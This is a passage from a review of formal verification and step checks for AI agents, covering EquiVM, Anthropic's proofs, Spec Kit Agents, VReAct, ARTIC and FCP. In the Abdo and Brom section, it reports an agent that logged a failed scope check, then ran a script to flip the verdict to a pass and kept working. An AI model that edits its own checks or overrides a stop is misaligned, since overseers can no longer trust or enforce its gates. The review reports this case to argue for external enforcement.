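- **Events.** Contracts write log entries that wallets and websites use to follow transactions. A contract that transfers 5 tokens but logs 500 could pass.
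- **Error data.** When a call reverts, the theorem does not check the message that comes with the failure.

Four of the nine theorems also have side conditions. Some exclude only impossible situations. For example, Comet's theorem applies to calls with less than 8.9 × 10¹⁵ units of gas, while a whole block has room for less than 10⁹. The condition for the Uniswap v4 pool manager excludes calls that somebody could make. One of the contract's functions returns as many stored values as the caller requests, but if the caller requests an enormous number, the size calculation wraps around and the function returns a malformed list. LlamaLend's theorem assumes that five storage variables contain valid addresses, because the contract's bytecode does not check for extra bits when it reads them.

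A larger gap comes from how the team obtains the specification. A script translates it from the contract's source code, and the agent then corrects it until it matches the bytecode. If the contract's author forgot to restrict a withdrawal function to the owner, the specification will also let anyone withdraw. The tests and the audit will find no difference, and the proof will succeed. In the terms used for the web shop, EquiVM establishes conformance to a description of the program but does not check fidelity to the author's wishes.

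One way to narrow this gap is to state what the contract should achieve and prove it about the specification. For their example token, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou proved that the balances always add up to the total supply. The refinement theorem then carries this property over to the bytecode. This is easier than proving the property directly about thousands of instructions, because the Stele program is short. But the property would also hold for a token that let anyone move other people's balances, since moving tokens does not change their total. Ruling that out would require another theorem.

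In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a formal verification company, similarly argue that AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. EquiVM partly supports this, because although its agents spent far more hours on proofs than on specifications, people had to answer far more questions about the specifications.

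### Anthropic and Theorem: 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a larger project that began with a much simpler property. Together with Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running libraries on huge numbers of generated inputs, which is called fuzzing.

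Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to part of a library. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no permitted input causes a failure. The proofs concern compiled RISC-V code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. They total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq. One program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

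EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests, inputs smaller than 64 MB, and a formal model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. Within these limits, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The library could still crash on a larger file, or when an application uses it in a way that none of the tests does.

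Within those limits, the proofs cover every input. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of its reserved memory.

Nobody had to write a new specification for each library, because "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them. But as with the export patch, a proof that a library never crashes does not show that it works correctly. Claude proved something stronger about the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, by showing that the code conforms to the published standard. That proof required a document defining correct output, which most software doesn't have.

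## Spec Kit Agents and VReAct: checks after each step of an agent's work

The proofs for EquiVM and zlib relied on exact descriptions of correct behaviour, but an agent's plan for a new software feature is usually a page of prose, with no theorem to prove. Two systems from 2026 use simpler checks on such artifacts. Spec Kit Agents checks for mistakes such as a plan that names files the project doesn't have. VReAct has a separate checker for each level of a specification, and ends the run with a stated reason if the agent runs out of retries.

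### A requirements file, a plan and a task list before the code

Spec Kit, a toolkit from GitHub, has a coding agent write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before it writes any code. Each is a text file that the agent uses in the next stage. In the web shop example, the first two files would be the requirement and the plan, and the task list might divide the change into three edits.

Spec Kit's `analyze` command checks whether the three files agree, according to Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit*. GitHub's *Reference* lists it among the toolkit's "quality gates", but it is a judge rather than a gate because the coding agent itself carries out the check.

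The files can agree with each other and still not fit the project. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) call this "context blindness" in *Spec Kit Agents*. An agent may, for example, ignore the project's conventions or plan to call a function that does not exist. Their system adds hooks, extra steps that the scaffold runs before and after each stage.

Before a stage, a *discovery hook* searches the project's files and history, without changing anything, and passes what it finds to the agent. If a feature has to save data, the hook may turn up the project's existing storage code, so that the agent does not add an unsupported library. After the stage, a *validation hook* checks the result:

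| Artifact | What the validation hook checks |
|---|---|
| Specification | It is consistent and fits the project's conventions |
| Plan | The files it names exist, and the project has the libraries it needs |
| Task list | The tasks are feasible and in a workable order |
| Code | The project's tests pass, and so do its linters, which flag suspicious or badly formatted code |

An ordinary program can check whether a file exists, but it can't judge whether a list of tasks is feasible. The hooks work from prompts and can use search tools and test runners, so they combine definite results from those tools with a model's judgement. Even checking for missing files takes some judgement, because a plan often names files that the agent is about to create.

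These checks mainly show that a plan could work in this project. A plan that puts duplicate removal in the wrong function would pass as long as that function exists.

### Higher scores from a model, fewer votes from people

Taghavi and Bhavani tested the hooks on 32 features in five open-source projects. An agent using the model MiniMax-M2.5 attempted each feature in four ways, with and without the three files and with and without hooks, which makes 128 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the resulting code from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability. The table shows the average of these four scores:

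| Project | Straight to code | Straight to code, with hooks | Three files first | Three files first, with hooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 3.21 | 3.58 | 3.10 | 3.52 |
| Airflow | 3.75 | 3.56 | 3.35 | 3.44 |
| Dexter | 3.65 | 3.31 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Plausible | 3.30 | 3.45 | 3.48 | 3.64 |
| Strapi | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.61 | 3.69 |
| All features | 3.46 | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.66 |

When the agent wrote the three files first, the hooks raised the average score from 3.51 to 3.66. The difference was statistically significant for the features that both versions completed. FastAPI's score rose by 0.42, and the other projects' scores rose by between 0.08 and 0.16. Writing the files without hooks made little difference overall, and on Airflow the agent did best when it went straight to code without hooks.

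Only part of the gain came from checking. Validation hooks alone, which check each artifact, raised the score by 0.06 points to 3.57. With only discovery hooks, it was 3.53. The full set of hooks also increased the agent's mean time from 24.0 to 37.2 minutes on the 16 features timed both with and without them.

Taghavi and Bhavani also asked people to compare the code written with and without hooks for six features. For both versions, the agent had written the three files first. The evaluators saw the two versions in random order and did not know which was which. Of their 60 votes, 19 went to the version without hooks, 8 went to the version with hooks, and 33 were ties.

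The vote is too weak to show that hooks make code worse. If the 27 votes that expressed a preference were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time. But they concern only six pairs of code changes, so they are not independent and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Still, the vote is the only direct evidence of what people think of the code, and it conflicts with the model's scores. The rise to 3.66 therefore shows that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the code higher marks, but it remains unclear whether a project's developers would prefer that code. In their conclusion, Taghavi and Bhavani call the gains consistent and do not mention the vote.

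The test results are also inconclusive. Between 99.7% and 100% of the projects' existing tests passed in every version, but those tests provide little information about a new feature.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues with fixes checked by tests, the success rate rose from 56.5% to 58.2% with hooks. That is about five more issues, which could be due to chance. In these runs the agent wrote code directly, so the result does not measure the effect of checking specifications, plans and task lists.

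Taghavi and Bhavani consider the main benefit to be catching mistakes before they affect later stages. They do not report how many artifacts the hooks rejected or how many of those were really wrong, so readers cannot estimate the rates of false alarms and missed faults. The vote and the significance test also cover only features that both versions completed, so neither would show a benefit if the hooks prevented some runs from failing.

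### What a reviewer finds, and whether the agent stops

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, provide some of the missing counts for a similar workflow, which they designed and used themselves. A separate reviewer agent compared each artifact with a fixed list of possible defects. In four projects, its first review reported a blocking defect in 15 of 20 artifacts, including all four specifications and all four task lists. The most common blocking defects were:

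- a technical claim in the specification without proof (15 findings)
- an acceptance criterion that depends on someone's opinion (11)
- a task whose test could not run as written (9)
- a decision that the specification failed to cover (8)

A hook that looks for missing files would find few of these. Some of the reviewer's findings may have been false alarms. Its instructions described finding nothing wrong as the usual outcome, but only 5 of its 111 reports listed no problems. Abdo and Brom had no independent record of which defects were real.

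They also examined what happened after a check failed. After each group of tasks, the main agent was supposed to compare the changed files with the files the tasks were allowed to change, and stop if they didn't match. It recorded 247 of these checks and flagged undeclared changes in 11, but the check stopped the work in only four of those. In one of the others, the agent recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the original verdict remained, but the agent continued anyway.

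Continuing was often harmless, because six of the 11 discrepancies came from a program that synchronized the folder with cloud storage, and others came from changes Abdo and Brom had requested. However, the same agent ran the check, judged the result and decided whether to obey the rule. Abdo and Brom suggest giving these jobs to an ordinary program, though they have not tested this.

### VReAct: a checker for each level of the specification

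*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) makes binding verdicts a basic part of its design. It starts from ReAct, a common pattern in which a model writes a thought, chooses an action, reads the result and repeats until it decides it has finished. In ReAct, the model selects its own strategy and judges its own results. If it makes no progress, it may continue until it reaches an outside limit.

VReAct adapts the *V-model*, which software engineers use to match each stage of design with a stage of testing. Engineers first write the requirements, then design the overall structure, and then design each part. They then test in the opposite order. Unit tests check the parts against their detailed designs, integration tests check the assembled parts against the overall structure, and acceptance tests check the finished product against the requirements. In a diagram, the design stages run down one arm of a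 V and the tests run up the other.

Afoud and Wu apply this to a single run of an agent. They illustrate it with a bug report about a program that loses the time zone of its timestamps:

| Level of specification | Paired checker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: the request and what would satisfy it | Acceptance check of the final result | The test from the bug report passes, and a judge decides whether the patch fixes the problem or merely satisfies that test |
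| Plan: the subtasks, their order and the data passed between them | Integration check of the combined results | The program's other tests still pass |
| Step: one action and the expected kind of result | Unit check of a single result | The edit applies to the file, and its own tests pass |

When a checker rejects a result, the agent goes back to the level paired with that checker. Suppose every edit passes its own tests, but together the edits break three tests that read the old timestamp format. The integration check fails, so the agent revises the plan and redoes only the edits that depend on the revised part.

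Each checker has two parts. The gates run first, without calling a model. A judge then checks only what passes the gates, and answers one question that the gates cannot. An ordinary program, the controller, enforces both results, so the agent cannot continue past a rejection the way the agent in Abdo and Brom's workflow did.

The controller also limits the number of rejections at each level. When the agent reaches a limit, the controller ends the run without an answer and reports which level failed and why, for example that the second edit failed its unit check because the patch would not apply. Another program can act on this message more easily than on a long transcript. The limits guarantee that every run ends, whatever the model does, but an answer that passes all the checks can still be wrong.

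### A pilot with five questions

Afoud and Wu have built the unit and acceptance checks, but not the integration check. They tested this partial system on five questions from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that each require several lookups. These five needed four lookups each. For every question, the agent could search 20 paragraphs, about four of which were relevant. It used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model. The 47 runs ended as follows:

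| Version | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct with a planner | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Gates and loop controls | 8 of 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Gates, loop controls and a planner | 1 of 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Gates, loop controls, a planner and judges | 4 of 7 | 3 | 0 |

The scores of 8 of 10 and 0 of 10 come from only five questions. Each version in the first four rows ran every question twice. Afoud and Wu report that the second runs with gates and no planner repeated the first ones exactly, because they had set the model to minimize randomness, so the 8 correct runs amount to four questions out of five. The plain agent ran each question once with a limit of 12 steps and once without a limit. It never submitted an answer in the limited runs, and in the others it called the same tool repeatedly until the company hosting the model cut it off.

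No version gave a wrong answer, so the pilot cannot show how many wrong answers the checkers would miss. In exploratory runs with two larger models, the plain agent did finish and sometimes gave fluent but wrong answers. The judge rejected some of these that had passed every gate, for example because the evidence was about a different person. Afoud and Wu conclude that agents should always have gates, and should also have judges where an agent is likely to give plausible but unsupported answers.

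In the pilot, gates rejected 24 results and judges rejected three. Gate rejections led to eight corrections, and judge rejections led to one. Afoud and Wu count a correction when the agent responds to a rejection with a different answer that then passes. The new answer need not be right, so the count does not show that eight wrong answers became correct. It is also weak evidence about whether gates are better than judges, because three versions used gates and only one used judges, and those judges saw only results the gates had accepted.

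The judges made only one correction, after the agent submitted a placeholder of three dots instead of an answer. Afoud and Wu later wrote a gate for this case in three lines of code. They recommend using a judge during development and writing gates for the mistakes it repeatedly catches.

Another judge, which reviewed plans, was less useful. It rejected every plan in all five of its runs, usually because the plan did not guarantee what a search would find. No plan can guarantee that, so writing a new one did not help. The system then stopped planning, treated the question as a single task and got four of the five right. The rejections had in effect helped, because when Afoud and Wu switched this judge off for two runs, the agent followed its plans and gave no answer in either.

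Across all the versions with gates, the agent was right in 1 of the 12 runs where it followed a plan and in 12 of the 15 where it did not. One reason is that a plan with four subtasks left only three of the 12 steps for each, just enough to search, read a paragraph and answer, but not to search again. Another is that an error in one subtask carried over into the next.

### Loop controls as another explanation

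The versions with gates also had three loop controls, which Afoud and Wu call guards:

- If the agent repeats an action, the scaffold returns the saved result with a warning.
- If the agent keeps producing output that the scaffold cannot read, the run ends.
- The scaffold shortens long search results before the model reads them.

None of these checks whether an answer is correct. But the plain agent failed by repeating the same action, which the first guard is designed to interrupt, so the guards alone might explain most or all of the improvement from 0 to 8 correct runs. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this and plan to test guards and gates separately. The version with gates also attached a description of the expected answer to the question, such as a person or an organization if the question began with "who", which may have helped too.

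Other experiments show some effects of limiting loops without changing the checkers. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents translated parts of a physics program from Fortran to C++, with one agent writing the code and the other reviewing it. One agent ran for 67 iterations when only the prompt stated the limit of 30, but no agent exceeded the limits when the scaffold enforced them.

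With the same model, Claude Opus 5, the runs with enforced limits finished 12 to 15 files at about $1 each. The two runs without enforcement finished 13 and 15 files at $1.88 and $1.18 each. Enforced limits seem to have saved money without increasing the number of finished files, though the two systems differed in other ways, such as which commands the agents could run.

*MuninAI* (2026) reports a similar result for a document-search agent. A cap of 30 tool calls reduced the longest run from 43 calls to 31, while scores for how well the sources supported the answers hardly changed. These results suggest that a limit mostly makes runs shorter and more predictable. The guard in VReAct may do more, because its warning lets the model try a different search. Only a test with guards and no gates would show how much the guard contributes.

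*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 published agent projects that found 68 confirmed cases of endless loops. The cause was often a retry loop with no limit.

Ending a run without an answer is most useful when the answer would have been wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested this for a monitor that uses fixed rules to stop suspicious runs. With one model, GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld the answer on 186 of 475 tasks. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong. A random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers, so the monitor did no better than chance. The VReAct pilot does not allow this comparison because the plain agent never gave an answer.

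### A four-hop question that passed every step check

One question in the pilot asks for the son of an Italian navigator. The navigator explored, for England, the eastern coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The correct answer is Sebastian Cabot. The table compares the lookups that the question requires with the plan that the agent followed:

| Step | What the question requires | What the plan asked for | What the agent found |
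|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Esparza's birthplace: Guadalajara, Mexico | The region where Esparza was born | Guadalajara, Jalisco, Mexico |
| 2 | The continent: North America | The navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region | Giovanni Battista Caviglia |
| 3 | The Italian who explored its eastern coast for England: John Cabot | The explorer of the east coast of "the region" found in step 2 | James Cook |
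| 4 | His son: Sebastian Cabot | The navigator whose name is the result of step 3 | Nothing |

The first three results all passed their unit checks, which test whether a result is non-empty, free of tool errors, of the expected type and present in a paragraph the agent retrieved. Step 2 required a person, and Caviglia is a person whose name appeared in the text. The checks do not test whether he was a father. Step 3 required an explorer, and Cook was one.

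The plan went wrong in step 2, which should have asked for a continent. Step 3 then looked for the east coast of a region, but step 2 had supplied a man's name. In step 4, the agent searched until it ran out of steps. It never submitted a final answer, so the acceptance check had nothing to examine. No version of the system solved this question.

Better checks of the individual results might have shown that Caviglia or Cook was wrong, but they could not have fixed the run, because no correct answers to these four steps would lead to Sebastian Cabot.

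### What a check on the joins would catch

Afoud and Wu propose that the missing integration check compare the type of result each step produces with the type the next step needs:

- Step 2 produces a person.
- Step 3 needs a region.

These types do not match, so a gate could, without calling a model, stop the run before step 3 and send the agent back to its plan. The export has the same kind of fault, because the patch assumes a sorted table that the plan does not guarantee. Afoud and Wu do not yet know how often such a gate would find a fault in practice.

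The mismatch is visible in the plan, so a gate could reject the plan before the agent searches for anything. The pilot's 11 gates for plans checked, for example, that each step declared the type of its result and did not refer to a later step. None compared a step's declared type with what the next step needed. A gate could make that comparison only if the planner also declared the type of each input.

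But matching types are not enough. If step 2 had asked for the country where Guadalajara lies, the answer, Mexico, would pass the gate because it is a region. The agent could then correctly identify someone who explored Mexico's east coast. Every step would be true and every type would match, but the agent would be answering a different question. Afoud and Wu would have a judge decide cases where the types match but the entities don't.

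In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) measured how often reasoning fails this way. They gave three models all the evidence needed to answer questions from MuSiQue and two similar collections, and human annotators examined 2,598 responses. In 145 of them, the evidence and earlier steps supported every step, but the reasoning as a whole did not answer the question or did not lead to the answer given. That was 7% of the responses in which every step had support. These cases accounted for 132 of the 484 wrong answers. Most wrong answers therefore had other causes, so checks on the individual steps are still necessary.

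In 51 of the 145 cases, the model pursued the wrong target, as in the example with Mexico. In another 69, the model reached the right answer in its reasoning but submitted a different one. For example, when asked whether "Moonstruck" or "Please Give" had the older director, one model correctly worked out that the director of "Moonstruck" was born first, but answered "Please Give". In the other 25, the reasoning was incomplete.

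Chu and colleagues compared several automatic checkers, each set to reject at most 5% of the sound responses. Checkers that compared the response with the evidence caught no more than 11% of the 145 cases. A judge that compared the question with the reasoning caught 67% of the cases with the wrong target. Another judge, which compared the reasoning with the final answer, caught 57% of the cases where the two did not match. Neither judge received the evidence, so each had only one comparison to make.

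*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related problem in mathematics. Models could solve every intermediate step but not the whole problem in 24% to 37% of groups of related problems, depending on the model. These figures exclude grading errors but include some problems whose list of steps left out a necessary one, so they overstate how often models fail to combine steps they can do.

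A value passed between two steps can also have the right type but still be wrong. Gurram changed one input in an agent's first tool call to a wrong value of the same type, for example by replacing London with Manchester in a request for the weather. Across seven models and 1,085 pairs of runs, one with the change and one without, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The agents rarely recovered by noticing the wrong result and repeating the call with the correct input. A gate that only compares types would accept Manchester, since it is also a city. A stricter gate could compare the value with the user's request, but only if the correct value appears there. North America does not appear in the question about Esparza, so a gate would have no value to compare with the result of step 2.

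## ARTIC: compiling written procedures into checked steps

VReAct's four-hop run failed because one step passed a person's name to a step that needed a region, and nothing checked for the mismatch. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTIC, which makes such checks possible. ARTIC starts from a prose procedure of the kind that companies and hospitals write for their staff, such as how to classify dangerous goods. It translates the procedure into steps that declare which artifacts they read and write. AI agents carry out the steps, while an ordinary program runs a check on each output and chooses the next step. A language model does the translating, so ARTIC also has to check the translation.

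### The patient-referral example

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a referral procedure from *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), a simulated healthcare workplace built for testing agents. The agent must place a patient in a program for either complex care or chronic disease. A high risk score or recent acute care qualifies a patient for complex care. This patient's heart failure has recently flared up, which counts as acute care, but the doctor's message asks for the chronic disease program.

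An agent that reads the whole procedure and all the records at once may follow the doctor's message and overlook the heart failure. It may also read "or" as "and" and turn the patient away for lacking a high risk score. Chen and colleagues attribute 13.2% of 5,886 failed runs in this setting to misread policy wording.

ARTIC calculates the risk score in one step and decides on complex care in the next. The second step receives only the score and the record of recent care, so the doctor's message can't influence the decision. The message goes to a later step that considers the chronic disease program. Dividing the procedure among several agents would not alone ensure this, because the agent that makes the decision might still receive everything.

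A program finds steps that need dividing by estimating how many branches each step contains, how much text its agent must track, and how much information would have to be kept if the agent's context were shortened partway through. The compiler model then revises the difficult steps. Every new artifact carries a penalty, which discourages needless splitting.

### What a step may read and write

Let Σ stand for the current artifacts and the constraints on them, w for an instruction in prose, and U for the artifacts that a step produces. The two main rules are:

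```
Agent step:  if    U is in Run(w, Σ)  and  Check(w, Σ, U) = ok
             then  agent(w) takes Σ to Σ ⊕ U

Sequence:    if    S1 takes Σ to Σ1  and  S2 takes Σ1 to Σ2
             then  S1; S2 takes Σ to Σ2
```

Run(w, Σ) is a set of possible outputs, because a model can respond differently to the same instruction. Σ ⊕ U means Σ with the new artifacts added, replacing any old ones of the same name. If an output fails its check, the rule gives no next state, so the following step cannot start. The scaffold can then retry the step. It also keeps earlier versions of each artifact, which helps developers find the one that failed.

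The code for each step receives only the artifacts that the step declares. ARTIC also searches the prompts for references to undeclared data. *Interpretable Context Methodology* (2026) describes a simpler design with the same kind of declaration. Each stage is a folder, and a text file lists what the stage reads, does and writes.

These rules control how the translated procedure runs, but they don't check it against the original prose. If the translation has "and" where the original has "or", every step can pass its check and the patient can still end up in the wrong program.

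### Three checks on the translation

An ordinary program first checks the translation's form. On every path to a step, the artifacts that the step reads must be available and have compatible types. Suppose a procedure says to retrieve the medical record if the risk score is high, and then to cross-check the patient's recent care. If the cross-check needs the record, a run for a low-risk patient will reach that step without it. The compiler must include the retrieval on both paths or change what the cross-check reads. LLVM's structural verifier applies a similar rule to variables.

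Next, a model judges whether the translation is faithful, one piece at a time. Suppose ARTIC has turned a passage N into two steps, C1 and C2, with an artifact passing between them. The model considers three claims:

1. N divides at this artifact into two parts, N1 and N2, which together give the same result as N.
2. C1 does only what N1 allows.
3. C2 does only what N2 allows.

If all three are true, C1 followed by C2 refines N. Xu and colleagues prove this and similar rules for branches and loops. For a branch, the model must also confirm that the condition divides the passage into the right cases.

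Finally, ARTIC tests the claims on invented cases. A model extracts the conditions from a passage and lists scenarios in which changing one condition changes the outcome. Models then simulate the source and the translation independently, and ARTIC compares the results. For a translation that had turned "or" into "and", the scenarios would look like this:

| High risk score | Recent acute care | Procedure ("or") | Translation ("and") |
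|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Complex care | Complex care |
| Yes | No | Complex care | Not eligible |
| No | Yes | Complex care | Not eligible |
| No | No | Not eligible | Not eligible |

Only the two middle rows reveal the mistake, so it matters how ARTIC chooses its scenarios.

In one real case, the procedure accepted referrals only from certain people, but the translation checked only that a referral message existed. One scenario included a referral from someone who did not qualify, with a medical reason that would otherwise have supported complex care. The two simulations gave different results, which pointed to the missing condition even though neither had access to the right answer. Checking the translation's form could not have found this fault, because the message was available and had the right type.

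Dry runs can vary only the conditions the model noticed, and two simulations that misread a phrase the same way will agree. Models also make mistakes when they simulate long procedures. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) had 15 models work through written arithmetic procedures, and average accuracy fell from 63% for 5 steps to 20% for 95. Several of those models were small, and referral rules are not arithmetic, but the result supports testing short passages instead of whole procedures. A mistake in only one of the two simulations will usually make them disagree, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than a missed fault.

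### Results on 488 cases

Ten of the 11 test domains come from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote the procedures and checked the tools and test data, which a model generated. Some procedures contain deliberate ambiguity and irrelevant details. The eleventh domain, Medical, has 25 cases from χ-Bench and covers only intake and program eligibility.

Xu and colleagues compared ARTIC with the original text, a clearer rewrite of the text by a model, and Python code that a coding agent wrote to carry out the procedure. The table shows the average percentage of cases solved across the 11 domains:

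| Model carrying out the procedure | Original text | Rewritten text | Code | ARTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62 | 66 | 73 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46 | 46 | 73 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60 | 76 | 72 | 85 |

The average gain over the original text is 28 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-120B, almost half the gain comes from two domains, order fulfillment (from 0% to 90%) and patient intake (from 9% to 97%). Xu and colleagues chose inexpensive models to carry out the procedures. A stronger model might follow the original text better and therefore gain less.

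The consistency tests used only the 25 Medical cases, with each one run ten times. With ARTIC, about 72% of the cases (18) came out right in all ten runs, compared with 16% (4) for the original text. Across six models, the success rate ranged from 72% to 88% with ARTIC and from 28% to 60% with the original text. All six models had the same outcome on 80% of cases with ARTIC and 48% with the text, although these figures include cases that all six got wrong.

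Compilation happens once per procedure. With GLM-5 as the compiler model, the first compilation cost under $3 on average for the SOP-Bench domains and took a median of less than five minutes, excluding later repairs. For Medical, compilation cost $2.02 with GLM-5, $13.27 with Sonnet 4.6 and $38.19 with GPT-5.4. The resulting workflows solved 20, 21 and 19 of the 25 cases, respectively, so the more expensive models brought no clear benefit.

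Xu and colleagues also switched off parts of ARTIC, again on the Medical cases and with GLM-4.7-Flash carrying out the steps:

| Splitting difficult steps | Judging local claims | Dry runs | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| On | On | Off | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| On | Off | Off | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Off | On | Off | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Off | Off | Off | 0 of 25 |

Using the original text also solved 48%, so translating it without any of these parts was worse than not translating it. Splitting difficult steps made the largest difference, and it helps by making each step easier to carry out. The other two parts check the translation for mistakes. Dry runs added only two cases, which could be chance.

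### Where plain text or code did better

ARTIC lost to another method in a few domains. In two of the simpler ones, the code solved up to three percentage points more cases, often by matching keywords. The same approach solved only 8% to 12% of the Medical cases. ARTIC had more trouble in two other domains (percentage of cases solved):

| Domain | Model | Original text | Rewritten text | Code | ARTIC |
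|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know Your Business | GLM-4.7-Flash | 48 | 52 | 66 | 64 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 44 | 32 | 66 | 62 |
| | Qwen3-235B | 48 | 52 | 66 | 62 |
| Warehouse inspection | GLM-4.7-Flash | 52 | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 58 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| | Qwen3-235B | 80 | 82 | 50 | 50 |

Staff following Know Your Business, a procedure for verifying companies, must use their experience to decide whether a mismatch, such as one between a company's name and its website, is a typing error or a sign of invented details. ARTIC can give this decision its own step and supply the right facts, but the model still has to make the judgement. For the same reason, many failures in χ-Bench would remain even with better structure. The largest group, 35.4%, came from wrong medical or procedural judgements, often by agents that had seen the relevant evidence.

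Xu and colleagues explain the warehouse inspection result the same way, but the explanation fits less well there. Qwen3-235B solved 80% of the cases from the original text, so it was able to make the necessary judgements. The experts consulted by Nandi and colleagues also rated this procedure the second easiest of 13. ARTIC scored exactly 50% with all three models, which suggests that the translation contained a mistake and every model followed it. If so, ARTIC's checks did not catch it. The drawback of ARTIC's consistency is that a wrong translation will fail in the same way on every run.

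### How far the compiler analogy holds

A procedure written in prose has no formal semantics, unlike the languages that CompCert translates, so Xu and colleagues define its meaning through simulation. A passage allows whatever results a model could reach by working through it. They prove that the translation is faithful if every local claim is true, but a model decides whether each claim is true. If that model always reads "or" as "and", then the procedure means "and" under the definition the proof uses.

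The claims also cover every possible patient, but dry runs test only a limited number of scenarios. The rule for sequences works only if all simulations of the source passage give equivalent results, and they may not if the passage is ambiguous. Passing validation is therefore more like passing a set of tests than having a compiler proof.

Faithfulness also does not ensure that an agent will carry out the steps correctly. By definition, a single step containing the entire original text is a faithful translation of it. But giving an agent that step is the same as giving it the original text, which is what ARTIC is meant to improve on.

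The value of the local claims depends on how often models judge them correctly. If a model were right about each of nine independent claims with probability 0.95, it would be right about all nine only 63% of the time. Xu and colleagues do not report such a rate, but similar systems give some idea of it. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026), a model turns sentences about who may access what into a fixed template, which an ordinary program compiles into a policy. To check a rule, the system writes it back in English and has a model judge whether the source sentence states it. Together with five fixed rules, this check flagged about 75 of 714 sentences and found 26 of the 31 that contained errors, so about two thirds of the flags were false alarms. In an earlier system by Habib and colleagues, tests of form alone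 caught only 9.2% of planted errors in meaning.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) found a similar gap between well-formed and faithful translations of mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of one agent's translations as well formed, but model judges rated only 57.7% as faithful. The judges agreed with human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

One alternative is to assign sentences a formal meaning by fixed rules, as *FOL-Proof* (2026) does to check translations into logic. In five test cases, however, it accepted a reading that was grammatically possible but not what people would ordinarily mean.

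The compiler analogy fits better when a formal version of the procedure already exists. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) started from machine-readable rules for tasks such as credit card applications. Their compiler uses no model, and they proved that it preserves the rules' logic as long as the agent reports tool results faithfully. Agents given the compiled procedure as text never performed significantly worse than agents given the official prose.

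Showing agents only the current part of the compiled procedure helped two strong models but reduced GPT-4o-mini's success on banking tasks from 75.2% to 48.8%. In this design, the model must report its own progress through the procedure and can still skip checks. In ARTIC, an ordinary program controls the order of steps, which may be why ARTIC also helped small models.

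## Formal Context Protocol: when the specification misreads the request

ARTIC depends on a model to judge whether a translated procedure still means what the original prose meant. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes the Formal Context Protocol, in which two models translate the same request separately and solvers look for cases where the translations disagree. Each such case becomes a question for the person who made the request.

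Shashank calls a formal version of a requirement a *reading*. It is a pair (A, φ), where φ is a property and A lists the assumptions under which φ must hold. An artifact conforms to the reading if φ holds in every behaviour of the artifact that respects A. The artifact, A and φ are all defined exactly, so a solver with enough time can determine conformance for a finite hardware design, and often for a small program. Fidelity is whether the reading matches the prose requirement. No program can determine fidelity in this way, because the prose has no formal semantics.

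A single example can show that a reading is wrong. Suppose one model applies "free shipping from $50" to the price before discounts, and another applies it to the price after discounts. A $52 order with a 10% coupon comes to $46.80, so shipping is free under the first reading but not the second. At least one reading must be wrong, and the shop's owner can say which without knowing formal notation. If the readings agree on every order, that is evidence that they are faithful to the request but not proof, because both models may have made the same mistake.

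### Eight ways to certify a requirement falsely

Shashank lists eight situations in which a proof can succeed without showing that the artifact does what the request asked. FCP has a check for each, and the check returns a concrete piece of evidence:

| What is wrong | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The property is empty | A rule applies only when a queue is full and empty at once | A proof that this never happens |
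| The assumptions exclude the artifact's own behaviour | A proof that a device answers within 10 cycles assumes that it is never busy for longer | A state of the device in which every input breaks the assumption |
| The reading misstates the request | The reading applies "from $50" to the wrong price | An order on which two readings disagree |
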